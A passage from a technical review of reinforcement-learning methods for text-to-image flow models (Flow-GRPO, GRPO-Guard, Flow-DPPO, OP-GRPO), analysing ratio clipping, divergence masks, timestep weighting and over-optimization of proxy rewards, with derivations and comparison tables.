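The size of a gradient is a poor guide to how much a step teaches the model. Suppose the noise at one step is small enough that it changes the final reward by about $s\,\epsilon\cdot g$, where $g$ is the reward's sensitivity to the next latent. In ordinary Flow-GRPO, averaging the noise times the advantage over many samples then gives $s\,g/S$, where $S$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Multiplying by the gradient scale gives

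$$\beta_t\,\frac{\sqrt{\Delta t}}{\sigma_t}\cdot\frac{s\,g}{S} = \beta_t\,\Delta t\,\frac{g}{S}.$$

The noise level cancels, so on average the unweighted update already gives more weight to steps that are longer or have a larger effect on the reward. *Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang et al., 2026) derives the same factor, $\beta_t\,\Delta t$, for how strongly the reward's gradient enters a GRPO update.

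The growth in gradient size at low-noise steps is mostly sampling error. With 65,536 coordinates, a noise vector has a length of about 256, while the average of noise times advantage has a length of at most 1. Equalizing gradient sizes therefore gives each step about the same amount of sampling error. This may be a good way to reduce variance, but it changes what the model learns. GRPO-Guard's combined factor of $s/\Delta t$ turns the average update into $\beta_t\,s\,g/S$. With equal steps, this multiplies the weight of the step at t = 0.9 relative to the step at t = 0.1 by nine, compared with the unweighted update.

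TempFlow-GRPO differs by also changing how advantages are computed. It adds noise at one step at a time and compares images that differ only in that noise. Dividing by each group's reward spread magnifies the tiny reward differences that late steps produce, so the average of noise times advantage has the same length at every step. With these advantages, the unweighted update does overemphasize late steps, and weighting by noise corrects this.

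The reward spread that He and colleagues measured is roughly the noise $s$ times the reward's sensitivity to it. With equal step sizes, $s$ is nine times larger at t = 0.9 than at t = 0.1, so the spread would fall ninefold even if the reward were equally sensitive to both steps. Equal sensitivity would therefore produce the close match they found between reward spread and noise level, so their measurements don't establish that the reward is more sensitive to early steps.

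The most direct test of equal scales is Lee and Ye's experiment, which used the schedule mentioned above to give every step the same scale when training FLUX with DanceGRPO. The reward rose slightly faster at first but ended below the unweighted baseline. This counts against equal scales as a general rule for raising reward. It is weaker evidence about GRPO-Guard, which aims to protect image quality and also changes the clipping.

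The best weighting probably depends on the reward. Lee and colleagues argue that low-noise steps matter less for GenEval because the earlier, high-noise steps mostly determine which objects an image contains. They concentrated their sampling on the high-noise steps and reached a GenEval score of 0.97 with an estimated fifth of TempFlow-GRPO's training compute. For an aesthetic reward, they got better results by generating more samples at low-noise steps to reduce sampling error, but they dropped one step that remained too noisy.

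Choosing which steps to train on is a form of weighting. *Timestep Weighting* (2026) shows, for a related family of methods, that giving a timestep's loss more weight has the same average effect, up to a constant, as sampling that timestep more often. By this logic, training only on the first half of the trajectory, as Ping and colleagues do, gives the second half a weight of zero.

Reweighting steps can't account for a step that helps one image and hurts another, because each step's weight is the same for every image. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* scores the model's estimate of the finished image after each step. In its example, one trajectory's score drops at t = 0.86 and the other's at t = 0.71, yet both finish near 0.90. Giving every step in a trajectory the same advantage rewards the bad steps along with the good ones, and a weight on t = 0.86 would apply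 equally to both images. The paper instead credits each step with its own change in score. *DenseGRPO* (2026) also estimates a separate reward for each step, and uses these rewards to adjust how much noise the sampler adds.

### The optimizer and the learning rate

Adam, the usual optimizer, divides each parameter's average gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. This largely cancels any factor that scales the gradients from all denoising steps equally, but it preserves the steps' relative weights. If low-noise steps produce large, erratic gradients, they increase the divisor and shrink every other step's contribution to the update. Reducing the weight of low-noise steps therefore raises the effective learning rate for high-noise steps, even if the nominal rate stays the same.

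A shared factor can still affect training in two ways. Lee and Ye cap the length of the whole gradient at 1 in all their runs, so a larger loss can trigger the cap more often. And when training includes a KL penalty, multiplying only the reward part of the loss by ten makes the penalty ten times weaker relative to it. Lee and Ye limit such effects by keeping the average weight fixed, as do He and colleagues. GRPO-Guard doesn't normalize its factor, but it uses no KL penalty.

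GRPO-Guard also lowers the learning rate, from 0.0003 in its baselines to 0.0001 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 0.0002 on FLUX. With Adam, cutting the rate to a third makes each parameter update about a third as large. If the velocity changes shrink by the same factor, path variance after one update falls ninefold, from 13 to about 1.5 in the earlier example. At that variance, even Flow-GRPO's original ratio would almost never cross its lower bound, so the lower rate alone could remove most of the clipping imbalance. Running ordinary Flow-GRPO at 0.0001 would show how much of GRPO-Guard's benefit comes from smaller updates.

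## Limiting the divergence instead of the ratio

RatioNorm balances the two clipping bounds, but whether a sample gets clipped still depends on that sample's own noise. An identity for total variation shows why this is a problem. At any latent,

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\bigl[\,|r-1|\,\bigr].$$

Clipping compares $|r-1|$ for a single sample with $\varepsilon$, but the distance between the policies depends on the average of $|r-1|$ over all the samples the old policy could have drawn. Qi and colleagues raised this objection for language models, and Ping and colleagues extended it to flow models.

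With a clip range of 0.2, the average of $|r-1|$ reaches the limit when total variation is 0.1. For a Gaussian step, this means $\lambda \approx 0.063$. At that policy change, 42% of samples fall outside the clip range, although every sample's ratio compares the same two policies.

The identity holds only for the full ratio. For small policy changes, the averaged ratio in Flow-GRPO's code is $D$ times closer to 1, so it badly underestimates total variation. For large changes, it behaves more like a measure of KL divergence, and noise matters less. The standard deviation of the averaged log-ratio falls from 55% of the size of its mean at $\lambda = 13$ to 21% at $\lambda = 89$. The single-sample objection is therefore strongest for small policy changes.

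### A lower bound on improvement

In Flow-DPPO (Flow Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization), published in June 2026, Ping and colleagues limit the divergence itself. They justify this with a bound on how much an update changes the expected reward $J$. For $T$ denoising steps,

$$J(\theta) - J(\text{old}) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\Bigl[R\sum_{t}(r_t-1)\Bigr] \;-\; 2\,\xi\,T(T-1)\,\bigl(D_{\mathrm{TV}}^{\max}\bigr)^2,$$

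where $\xi$ is the largest possible absolute reward and $D_{\mathrm{TV}}^{\max}$ is the largest total variation at any latent.

The first term on the right is the improvement estimated from the old policy's samples. The second is a penalty for ignoring, as per-step ratios do, that the new policy will reach different latents. This error arises only when the policy changes at both an earlier and a later step, so the penalty grows with the number of pairs of steps and with the square of the total variation.

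An appendix gives an alternative penalty, $4\xi$ times the expected sum of the total variations along a trajectory. It is smaller than the original penalty when the policy change is large.

The bound is too loose to set a practical threshold. With ten steps and rewards between 0 and 1, a total variation of 0.1 gives a penalty of 1.8, which is more than the range of the reward. Keeping the penalty below 0.01 would require $\lambda$ to be below about 0.00035 at every latent.

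Ping and colleagues also trained with only three random steps per image and made the rest deterministic. At a deterministic step, any change in the next latent makes the total variation 1, so the theorem as stated gives no useful guarantee for those runs. The bound supports limiting divergence, but it doesn't prove that Flow-DPPO improves the reward at every update.

### The divergence mask

Flow-DPPO measures the policy change at each latent with the exact KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \|\Delta\mu\|^2/(2s^2) = \lambda/2$, which doesn't depend on the sampled noise. Training already computes the current mean to get the ratio, so the divergence adds negligible computation once the program has saved the old mean. The exact divergence is harder to compute for language models, whose vocabularies can exceed 100,000 tokens, so Qi and colleagues approximate it, either by comparing the sampled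 token with all others combined or by tracking only the most likely tokens.

Flow-DPPO multiplies each sample's term in the objective by a mask:

$$M = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } D_{\mathrm{KL}} > \delta \ \text{ and } \ A\,(r-1) > 0,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The first condition checks whether the policy has moved too far at this latent. The second checks whether the update would raise a probability that has already risen or lower one that has already fallen. Like PPO, the mask keeps updates that appear to reverse these changes.

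Suppose the clip range is 0.2, the divergence threshold is 0.02, and two samples have positive advantages. At the first latent, the policy has barely moved, with $\lambda = 0.01$ and a KL divergence of 0.005. The sampler drew $z = 2.5$, so the ratio is $e^{0.25-0.005} = 1.28$. Clipping drops this sample, but the mask keeps it because the divergence is below the threshold. At the second latent, $\lambda = 0.25$ and the KL divergence is 0.125, about six times the threshold, so the mask drops the sample. Clipping keeps it because the sampler drew $z = 0.5$, which gives a ratio of only 1.13.

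### What the threshold measures

Ping and colleagues define the divergence in the mask as the KL divergence in their main text and on their project page, but their algorithm box uses $\|\Delta\mu\|^2$, without dividing by $2s^2$. In an appendix, they treat the two as equivalent after rescaling, which is true at one noise level but not across several.

A fixed threshold on the squared shift would limit raw displacement, as RatioNorm does, so it would allow a larger path variance at less noisy steps. A threshold on KL divergence limits the shift to the same multiple of the noise level at every step, which is closer to what the bound requires.

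The published thresholds are $10^{-7}$ for Flow-GRPO's sampler and $10^{-6}$ for CPS. Ping and colleagues attribute this tenfold difference to the samplers' KL scaling, but scaling alone doesn't explain it. With equal steps and their noise setting of 0.8, their formulas make the KL divergence only about 1.4 times larger under CPS for the same velocity change.

The formulas also sum over coordinates, while the thresholds look suited to an average. A threshold of $10^{-7}$ corresponds to a total variation of only 0.02% if the code sums, but 4.6% ($\lambda = 0.013$) if it averages over 65,536 coordinates. The verl-omni documentation for the method of Ping and colleagues describes an average, with division by $2s^2$ as a setting users can switch on, and recommends a threshold of $10^{-5}$. Because verl-omni is a separate implementation, its documentation doesn't establish which formula produced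 the published results.

Even with averaging, $10^{-7}$ is very strict. Flow-GRPO's lower clipping bound excludes 16% of samples only when $\lambda$ reaches about 7.6, nearly 600 times the Flow-DPPO threshold. Flow-DPPO's limit is therefore much tighter than Flow-GRPO's as well as different in kind. A Flow-GRPO run with a smaller clip range would help separate the effects of these two differences.

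A single update could push nearly every latent past a threshold as strict as $10^{-7}$. Suppose, for illustration, that path variance per coordinate averages 0.0003 over the last five of ten equal steps, and that velocity changes are similar throughout. With Flow-GRPO's schedule, the KL divergence per coordinate would be about $5\times10^{-6}$ at t = 0.9 and $3\times10^{-5}$ at t = 0.6, both far above the threshold. The mask would then drop samples based only on the sign of $A(r-1)$.

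Flow-DPPO also uses the same threshold at every step. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the divergence mask for language models likewise has one threshold for all token positions. The alternative penalty in the Flow-DPPO bound depends on the sum over steps, so it would allow a looser limit at one step in exchange for tighter limits at others.

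### Ablations of the threshold and the asymmetry

Ping and colleagues tested the mask's two conditions on Stable Diffusion 3.5 with CPS. The reward was GenEval2, a benchmark that checks whether images match detailed descriptions of objects and their arrangement.

A threshold of $10^{-5}$ made training less stable and gave a worse final result. A threshold of $10^{-7}$ slowed early learning, but made training more stable and gave a slightly better final result. A tighter threshold puts more latents outside the trust region, so these results suggest that restraining more samples helps, but they don't show that KL divergence is the best way to choose them.

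Removing the asymmetry had a larger effect, causing training to collapse. The mask then dropped every sample at a latent where the divergence exceeded the threshold, including those that would have pulled the policy back. Ping and colleagues explain that training ignored too many samples to make progress, but that would explain stalling better than collapse. The loss of corrective gradients may matter more, because samples from other latents keep changing the shared weights and no samples at the masked latents counteract the change.

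### The direction test still uses the ratio

Flow-DPPO only partly resolves the single-sample objection, because its mask also depends on the sign of $r-1$, which contains sampling noise even though the KL divergence does not. Once the divergence exceeds the threshold, the mask can drop a sample with a ratio of 1.01 and keep one with a ratio of 0.99, even if both have the same starting latent and the same advantage.

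Some dependence on the sample is necessary, because different samples push the mean in different directions, but the ratio doesn't identify the direction exactly. If we measure positions along $\Delta\mu$ in units of the step's noise, with the old mean at 0, then the current mean is at $\sqrt\lambda$ and the sample is at some $z$. The ratio exceeds 1 when the sample is closer to the current mean than to the old one, that is, when $z > \sqrt\lambda/2$. But training on a good sample pulls the current mean toward that sample, which moves it away from the old mean only if $z > \sqrt\lambda$.

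For example, suppose the current mean is at 1 and a good sample is at 0.7. The update pulls the mean toward 0.7, which is back toward the old policy, but the mask treats it as moving away because the ratio is above 1. For a bad sample at 0.7, the mask makes the opposite error and keeps an update that pushes the mean further from the old policy.

In an appendix, Ping and colleagues derive the corrected test, which replaces $A(r-1) > 0$ with $A(\log r - D_{\mathrm{KL}}) > 0$, but they don't evaluate it. The table shows the share of samples each test would drop at a latent above the threshold, assuming the sample's noise is independent of the policy change.

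| Path variance λ | Positive advantage, ratio test | Positive advantage, corrected test | Negative advantage, ratio test | Negative advantage, corrected test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.013 | 48% | 45% | 52% | 55% |
| 1 | 31% | 16% | 69% | 84% |
| 13 | 3.6% | 0.02% | 96% | 99.98% |

The two tests disagree on about 2% of samples at $\lambda = 0.013$ and 15% at $\lambda = 1$, and never on more than about 16%. The simpler test is therefore a reasonable approximation when the threshold keeps $\lambda$ small.

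The table also suggests that Flow-GRPO's clipping fails more seriously on samples with negative advantages than on those with positive ones. At $\lambda = 13$, its upper bound stops almost no samples with positive advantages, but almost none need stopping under the corrected test. Most are behind the current mean, so reinforcing them pulls the policy back. Penalizing samples behind the mean pushes the policy further away, and Flow-GRPO's lower bound stops only about half of those updates.

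Qi and colleagues found something similar in a language model. They began with an unstable method with no mask, then blocked only negative-advantage updates to tokens whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. This stabilized training, although the blocked updates were at most 0.5% of the total. Language models differ from flow models in many ways, so this result is only suggestive for flow models.

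The corrected test is also limited because it considers only movement along $\Delta\mu$. With 65,536 coordinates, a sample's noise is almost entirely perpendicular to $\Delta\mu$, and perpendicular movement always adds to the divergence. By Ping and colleagues' formula for the divergence after an update, a good sample at $z = -1$ with $\lambda = 0.013$ reduces the divergence only if it moves the mean by less than about 1% of the existing displacement, and a longer move increases it. They propose a fuller predictive mask that accounts for this, but it is also untested and would need an estimate of how far each update moves the mean. Even that estimate would treat the mean as moving independently at each latent, although every sample changes the same network.

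Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL*, tried a corrected direction test on language models. It improved training in all four of their model and precision settings. They also compared the decisions of the corrected test and the ratio test with the actual change in divergence after one update, using 61 random seeds. On average, 1,435 tokens per seed were outside the trust region, and the tests disagreed on about 82 of them. Divergence increased for 34.2% of the disputed tokens that the corrected test kept and 36.9% of those that the ratio test kept. The corrected test did better on 38 of the 61 seeds, so its advantage at the token level was small. Its remaining errors probably occur because other tokens also affect the shared weights.

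### Training on the same images twice

Generating images takes a lot of compute, so Ping and colleagues tested whether Flow-DPPO could train on each batch twice. Their standard setting generated 64 groups of 16 images and trained on them once. One alternative used 32 groups twice, which halved the number of images generated, and another used 64 groups twice. With both samplers, Flow-DPPO kept improving over long runs with reused images, while the clipped baselines leveled off or got worse.

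There is good theoretical reason to expect limiting the KL divergence to work better than limiting the ratio. As shown earlier, once training has used an image, even slight alignment between the update and that image's noise can sharply raise a good sample's ratio. This alignment doesn't distort the KL divergence, which depends only on the two means.

However, the alignment does affect the direction test. After the first pass, good samples tend to have ratios above 1 and bad samples ratios below 1, so the mask would drop most samples wherever the divergence exceeds the threshold. Flow-DPPO may be stable partly because it skips much of the second pass. Reporting the share of masked samples in each pass would test this.

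The experiment compares Flow-DPPO with Flow-GRPO and CPS training but not with GRPO-Guard, so it doesn't show whether centering the ratio or just tightening the clip range would also make reuse stable.

The number of parameter updates is also unclear. Ping and colleagues write that two passes mean two gradient steps. If this is literally true, the standard setting would make only one update per batch, so the divergence would always be zero and the mask would have no effect. Their background section describes splitting each batch into several minibatches, which would resolve the problem, but the paper doesn't specify the number of minibatches.

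### Replaying images from much older policies

*OP-GRPO* goes further and reuses images from earlier batches. It saves the highest-reward image from a group, along with its latents and log-probabilities, and later uses it to replace one of the new images in another group for the same prompt. By then, the policy that generated the saved image may be many updates out of date.

As mentioned earlier, OP-GRPO measures the clipped ratio from the old policy rather than from the policy that generated the image, so clipping limits only the change during the current round of training. It corrects for the image's age with a separate weight on the whole trajectory:

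$$w = \prod_t \frac{p_{\text{old}}(x_{t-\Delta t}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\text{gen}}(x_{t-\Delta t}\mid x_t,c)},$$

where $p_{\text{gen}}$ is the policy that generated the image. Clipping dropped only 11.8% of replayed samples, compared with more than 40% when the researchers measured the ratio from the generating policy. Training diverged when the researchers removed the weight.

Another problem was that the log-probabilities of replayed samples fell sharply over the last few denoising steps, where there is so little noise that even a small shift in the mean is large by comparison. OP-GRPO therefore keeps the saved latents only up to a chosen step and generates the rest with the current policy. Without this truncation, training was again unstable. The complete method matched Flow-GRPO's final performance with 34.2% as many training steps on average.

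Qi and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about which policy the limit should be measured from. Their training collapsed when they measured divergence from recomputed probabilities instead of from the policy that had generated the text. Those two policies had identical parameters and differed only because the generation and training programs computed different probabilities. The results are compatible if the trust region should surround whichever policy the weighted samples represent. OP-GRPO's weight is supposed to make replayed images represent the old policy, so limiting the distance from that policy makes sense as long as the weight is accurate.

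That is hard to achieve with so many coordinates. If the path variance between the generating policy and the old policy is only 1 at each of ten steps, the median weight is $e^{-5}$, or about 0.007, and most replayed images would contribute almost nothing. If the code averages log-probabilities over 65,536 coordinates, as Flow-GRPO's does, the same weight becomes 0.9999, which is too close to 1 to correct much of the difference between the two policies.

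The weight also doesn't account for how OP-GRPO chooses the images. It corrects for images drawn at random from an earlier policy, but the buffer keeps only the best images from each group. So even if every probability is exact, the update is biased toward unusually successful images, contrary to the paper's claim that the correction makes it unbiased.

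## Does failed clipping cause over-optimization?

The fixes described above all limit how much the policy can change on one batch of images. Wang and colleagues wanted a better limit because Flow-GRPO was ruining images while its reward kept rising. They call this implicit over-optimization and blame failed clipping for it.

Detecting over-optimization requires two kinds of score. The proxy score is the reward that training maximizes, such as how accurately an image spells the requested words. Gold scores are measures of quality that training doesn't maximize. If the proxy score rises while the gold scores fall, the model is over-optimizing.

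Over-optimization also happens outside flow models. *Better Call Reward* (2026) recounts that in 2022 Gao and colleagues used PPO to train language models against a learned reward model. They found that as the policy moves away from its starting point, the true reward typically rises, peaks and then falls, while the proxy score keeps improving. Token ratios in language models don't involve averaging over a latent, so over-optimization can occur even with ordinary clipping. Failed clipping could still make it worse.

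### The argument and the main results

Wang and colleagues' explanation depends on four claims:

1. The distribution of the importance ratio lies too far to the left.
2. Updates from samples with positive advantages therefore escape clipping.
3. Without that restraint, the policy moves further than intended.
4. The extra movement exploits flaws in the proxy score.

GRPO-Guard trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO and FLUX.1-dev with DanceGRPO, each with and without its proposed changes. None of the runs used a KL penalty. The proxy reward in each run was GenEval, text rendering or, for Stable Diffusion only, PickScore.

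The gold score combines HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, three learned models that score images. Wang and colleagues ran all three on the PickScore validation prompts, divided each score by the untrained model's score, and averaged the three ratios, so the untrained model has a gold score of 1.00.

| Model and proxy | Training steps | Proxy score, baseline | Proxy score, GRPO-Guard | Gold score, baseline | Gold score, GRPO-Guard |
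|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5, GenEval | 1,860 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SD 3.5, text rendering | 480 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| SD 3.5, PickScore | 1,020 | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX, GenEval | 1,260 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| FLUX, text rendering | 540 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

GRPO-Guard had the higher gold score in all five comparisons, at nearly the same proxy score. On Stable Diffusion, it prevented almost all of the drop in gold score from text-rendering training but only about 30% of the drop from GenEval training. PickScore training raised the gold score above 1 with both methods, so by this measure it caused no over-optimization.

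Prompt alignment also fell when Flow-GRPO trained Stable Diffusion on text rendering. The untrained model scored 0.63 on GenEval, which this run did not train on. The score fell to 0.52 with Flow-GRPO and rose to 0.65 with GRPO-Guard. (The paper gives the difference between the two methods as 0.07, but it is 0.13.) On FLUX, text-rendering training barely changed the GenEval score with either method.

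The size of the gold-score gains depends on how the composite weights its parts. ImageReward has an arbitrary zero point, so dividing by the untrained model's score can magnify small changes. ImageReward accounts for about two thirds of GRPO-Guard's gain on text rendering with Stable Diffusion. But GRPO-Guard scored higher on all three judges in every comparison, so the direction of the gains doesn't depend on the weighting. The table compares single checkpoints without error bars, which matters most for the small difference on PickScore.

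Human evaluators also compared 100 pairs of images from the GenEval and text-rendering runs. Wang and colleagues report in the paper that GRPO-Guard had a clear advantage in image quality and overall preference, and on the project page they also report one in prompt alignment. With 100 pairs, a win rate near 60% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the sample is large enough to detect a big difference. The results are good evidence that the gold scores track something people can see. But the evaluators compared the complete method with the baselines, so the results can't show which change helped.

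### Does the policy move further than intended?

The left shift follows from the formula for the averaged ratio, and it appears in both the audit of the miniature model and GRPO-Guard's histograms.

No positive-advantage samples reached the upper clipping bound in Flow-GRPO. This could cause over-optimization only if the updates from those samples needed to be clipped. But the corrected direction test showed that where the policy has moved far, reinforcing most of these samples moves it back.

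Clipping also can't change the first update on a batch, as *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) confirms for language models. In *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026) ran Flow-GRPO with most of its official defaults and made two updates per batch (2,000 training steps from 1,000 rounds of image generation). If Wang and colleagues kept that setting, clipping had no effect on 240 of the 480 updates in the text-rendering run. By contrast, GRPO-Guard's lower learning rate and gradient reweighting affect every update.

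To locate the damage within the denoising process, Wang and colleagues had the over-optimized model predict the finished image from each step. At high noise, it predicted simple layouts containing little beyond the main subjects, such as a dog and a table. At low noise, it failed to refine details and left noise and artifacts in the image. Because all steps share the same weights, bad updates at one step could damage the others, so a clipping imbalance confined to the last trained step could explain this pattern. Training the model too hard at every step would produce much the same pattern.

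The claim that the policy moves too far is the easiest to test, because we can measure the policy's KL divergence from the pretrained model. Wang and colleagues don't report this divergence, but Ping and colleagues measured it in their own runs, which used GenEval2 as the reward, alone or with other rewards.

| Model and reward | KL, Flow-GRPO | KL, GRPO-Guard | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5, single reward | 0.00234 | 0.00205 | −12% |
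| SD 3.5, several rewards | 0.00381 | 0.00333 | −13% |
| FLUX.2 (9B), single reward | 0.00077 | 0.00107 | +39% |
| FLUX.2 (9B), several rewards | 0.00079 | 0.00101 | +28% |

GRPO-Guard moved the policy slightly less on Stable Diffusion and considerably more on FLUX.2, a newer model. If the left shift were the main reason for excessive movement, removing it should reduce movement on both. The comparison doesn't hold reward constant, so some of GRPO-Guard's extra movement may have produced extra reward. Still, the results suggest that repairing the ratio doesn't reliably keep the policy close to where it started, which is unsurprising because clipping doesn't limit drift across batches.

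Wang, Priye and colleagues saw a different failure when they trained Stable Diffusion on PickScore with their version of RatioNorm. Between training steps 40 and 80, the mean PickScore on validation prompts fell from 0.8325 to 0.8126 while path variance at the late denoising steps grew. Over-optimization would have raised PickScore, the proxy reward, so this looks like ordinary instability. The run does show that policy changes can grow even when the ratio is centered.

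### Exploiting the proxy or drifting where it is blind

In the text-rendering run, lettering filled more and more of the image until the model produced little besides correct text. This looks like exploitation of the reward, which depends only on the lettering. Leaving out the rest of the scene doesn't lower the score, and large lettering is probably easier for the scorer to read.

Other defects are harder to explain this way. DanceGRPO's images developed horizontal and vertical stripes, and it isn't obvious why an object detector or a text reader would reward them.

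McAllister and colleagues attribute over-optimization instead to noise, which they say makes up most of each update. Flow-GRPO reinforces the random perturbations that led to above-average images, but only a small part of each perturbation was related to the reward. The rest pushes the model in random directions. Nothing corrects the changes that the reward doesn't measure, so style and image quality drift.

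This fits the earlier calculation that sampling error is much larger than the useful signal in a denoising step's gradient. It also fits McAllister and colleagues' long Flow-GRPO runs, in which grid-like artifacts appeared, faded and came back. If the reward favored the grids, they should have stayed, so McAllister and colleagues infer that the reward weakly penalized them.

Their alternative method generates two images from the same starting noise and moves the predicted velocities toward the better one, which makes the updates less noisy. They never saw the grids with this method, even after equally long training. Two of their ablations also bear on clipping:

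- Replacing Flow-GRPO's sampler with their own, while keeping its policy gradients, raised the best score on OneIG-Bench, an independent test of prompt alignment, from 79.56 to 82.94.
- Replacing their method's clipping rule with PPO's changed its best score only from 84.25 to 83.91, although PPO clipping needed a different noise schedule to work this well.

So an independent quality measure can improve substantially even when the ratio isn't repaired. The first result doesn't entirely rule out clipping as a factor, because a different sampler adds different amounts of noise, which also changes the ratio's distribution.

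If random drift is the main problem, clipping could still matter, because looser clipping allows more drift. But the damage would then come from the size and noisiness of the updates in general, rather than from the imbalance between positive and negative samples in particular.

### A KL penalty prevents most of the damage

Flow-GRPO provides the best evidence that failed clipping isn't enough to cause over-optimization. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 with and without a penalty on KL divergence from the pretrained model, and measured image quality on DrawBench, a varied set of prompts. The DeQA scores in the table come from a model that rates visual quality.

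| Run | Proxy score | DeQA | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 4.07 | 0.87 | 3.33 |
| GenEval, no KL penalty | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 2.94 |
| GenEval, KL penalty | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 3.51 |
| Text rendering, no KL penalty | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 3.15 |
| Text rendering, KL penalty | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 3.42 |

With the penalty, the model took longer to train but reached nearly the same proxy scores and kept almost all of its visual quality, even though Flow-GRPO's clipping was unchanged. Because of the penalty, Liu and colleagues report very little reward hacking, while Wang and colleagues, who left it out, report severe hacking with the same algorithm.

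A narrower claim could still be true given these results: failed clipping makes over-optimization worse when nothing else restrains the policy. The results also show that a high proxy score doesn't require damaged images. Some of the policy's movement in the unpenalized runs was unnecessary for the reward, as expected under McAllister and colleagues' explanation.

In the supplement to the CVPR version of their paper, Wang and colleagues compared Flow-GRPO and GRPO-Guard on text rendering, each with and without a KL penalty (coefficient 0.04). The penalty slowed Flow-GRPO's learning substantially. With or without the penalty, GRPO-Guard learned faster and reached a higher gold score than Flow-GRPO did with it.

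However, the same penalty coefficient may not restrain both methods equally. With ten equal steps and Flow-GRPO's noise schedule, GRPO-Guard multiplies the reward's gradient by about 6.6 at t = 0.9 and 0.7 at t = 0.1. If the code doesn't rescale the penalty to match, the penalty is much weaker relative to the reward at the noisy steps. That could explain why GRPO-Guard learns faster. It explains the higher gold score less easily, because a weaker penalty should normally allow more over-optimization, so this comparison is still evidence in GRPO-Guard's favor.

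Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to GRPO-Guard's ability to pick out harmful updates and leave harmless ones alone. But clipping depends only on the ratio and the advantage, which is computed from the proxy reward, and neither directly measures image quality.

The GRPO-Guard paper also acknowledges that its method can't eliminate reward hacking that comes from flaws in the reward model. Its GenEval run on Stable Diffusion is consistent with this, since most of the quality loss remained after the clipping repair. The paper suggests larger and more comprehensive reward models, which would make training more expensive. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* lists clipping repair as one of several remedies, alongside regularization with real data and rewards that penalize visible artifacts.

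### What the ablation isolates

Wang and colleagues tested the parts of GRPO-Guard separately by training Stable Diffusion on text rendering for 480 steps. They report the following patterns in the training curves.

| Version | Effect on the proxy score | Effect on the gold score |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio centered | None reported | Much smaller decline than the baseline |
| RatioNorm (centered and rescaled) | Slightly slower growth | Smaller decline still |
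| Complete GRPO-Guard | Modest speedup from reweighting | Decline remains much smaller |
| Ordinary ratio with TempFlow-GRPO's weighting | Much faster growth | Much earlier and rapid decline |

The comparison between RatioNorm and TempFlow-GRPO's weighting is the most informative because both scale the gradients in the same way, but only RatioNorm changes the ratio that clipping uses. If everything else were equal, the large difference in gold scores would be strong evidence that clipping matters.

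The versions in the ablation may also have differed in learning rate and clip range, which Wang and colleagues don't give for each one. If the TempFlow version used the baseline's settings and the RatioNorm version used GRPO-Guard's, then RatioNorm was trained with a third of the learning rate and a much tighter clip range.

The benefit from centering alone is surprising. In the earlier example at λ = 13, centering with the baseline's clip range stopped only a few more positive-advantage samples and readmitted nearly half of the negative-advantage ones. If unrestrained positive updates were the problem, centering should help only slightly.

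The readmitted samples may have helped, because they come from below-average images and push the model away from whatever lowered those images' scores. But when the proxy is a text reader, only misspelling lowers the score, so it isn't clear why this would protect image quality. A lower learning rate or tighter clip range in the centered run would be a simpler explanation. Repeating the ablation with identical settings, and publishing the share of clipped samples for each sign of the advantage, would show which explanation is right.

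### Slower drift and matched comparisons

The main results have the same confounds. GRPO-Guard used a third of the baseline's learning rate on Stable Diffusion and two thirds on FLUX, along with a much tighter clipping range.

Slower learning could still be the explanation despite the nearly equal proxy scores, because both methods had almost reached the maximum scores on GenEval and text rendering on Stable Diffusion by the time they were compared. Flow-GRPO's proxy score rose quickly, so it may have plateaued long before the final step while the model continued to drift. It would be fairer to compare the methods when each first reached, say, 0.90 on text rendering.

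A lower learning rate could help preserve image quality even at the same proxy score. Suppose each update combines a small step toward higher reward with a larger step in a random direction, both proportional to the learning rate. The steps toward higher reward add up directly, while the random steps partly cancel, so only their squared lengths add up. With a third of the learning rate, reaching the same reward takes three times as many updates, each with a ninth of the squared random movement, so the total squared drift is a third of what it was. Real training is more complicated, but this shows how smaller updates could protect image quality without any change to clipping.

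To help separate these explanations, we could save many checkpoints from each method, measure their KL divergence from the pretrained model, and compare proxy and gold scores at equal divergence. If the scores matched, GRPO-Guard would be helping mainly by slowing the policy down, and a lower learning rate or earlier stopping should work about as well. If GRPO-Guard had higher gold scores at the same divergence and proxy score, it would be moving the policy in a better direction.

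Even this second result wouldn't show that the ratio correction was responsible, since gradient reweighting also changes the direction of training. The test should therefore include Flow-GRPO with GRPO-Guard's learning rate, and Flow-GRPO with a tighter clip range. It should also measure the unscaled change in the predicted velocity. The same velocity change adds much less to the KL divergence at noisy steps, so a method that shifts training toward those steps can appear to change the model less than it does.

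Training with one update per batch would be a simpler test of whether over-optimization requires failed clipping, because clipping would have no effect. If the gold score still fell as the proxy score rose, over-optimization must have another cause. Comparing the size of that fall with the fall in a two-update run at equal divergence would indicate how much failed clipping contributes.

### Diversity

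In the PickScore runs, the gold score rose, but Wang and colleagues saw damage when they looked at the images. Flow-GRPO produced distorted bodies and nearly identical faces from different random seeds, while GRPO-Guard produced more realistic bodies and more varied faces. The gold score can't detect repeated faces because it is computed for each image separately. It also combines models of human preference, and PickScore is also such a model, so the gold score probably misses some of the same flaws.

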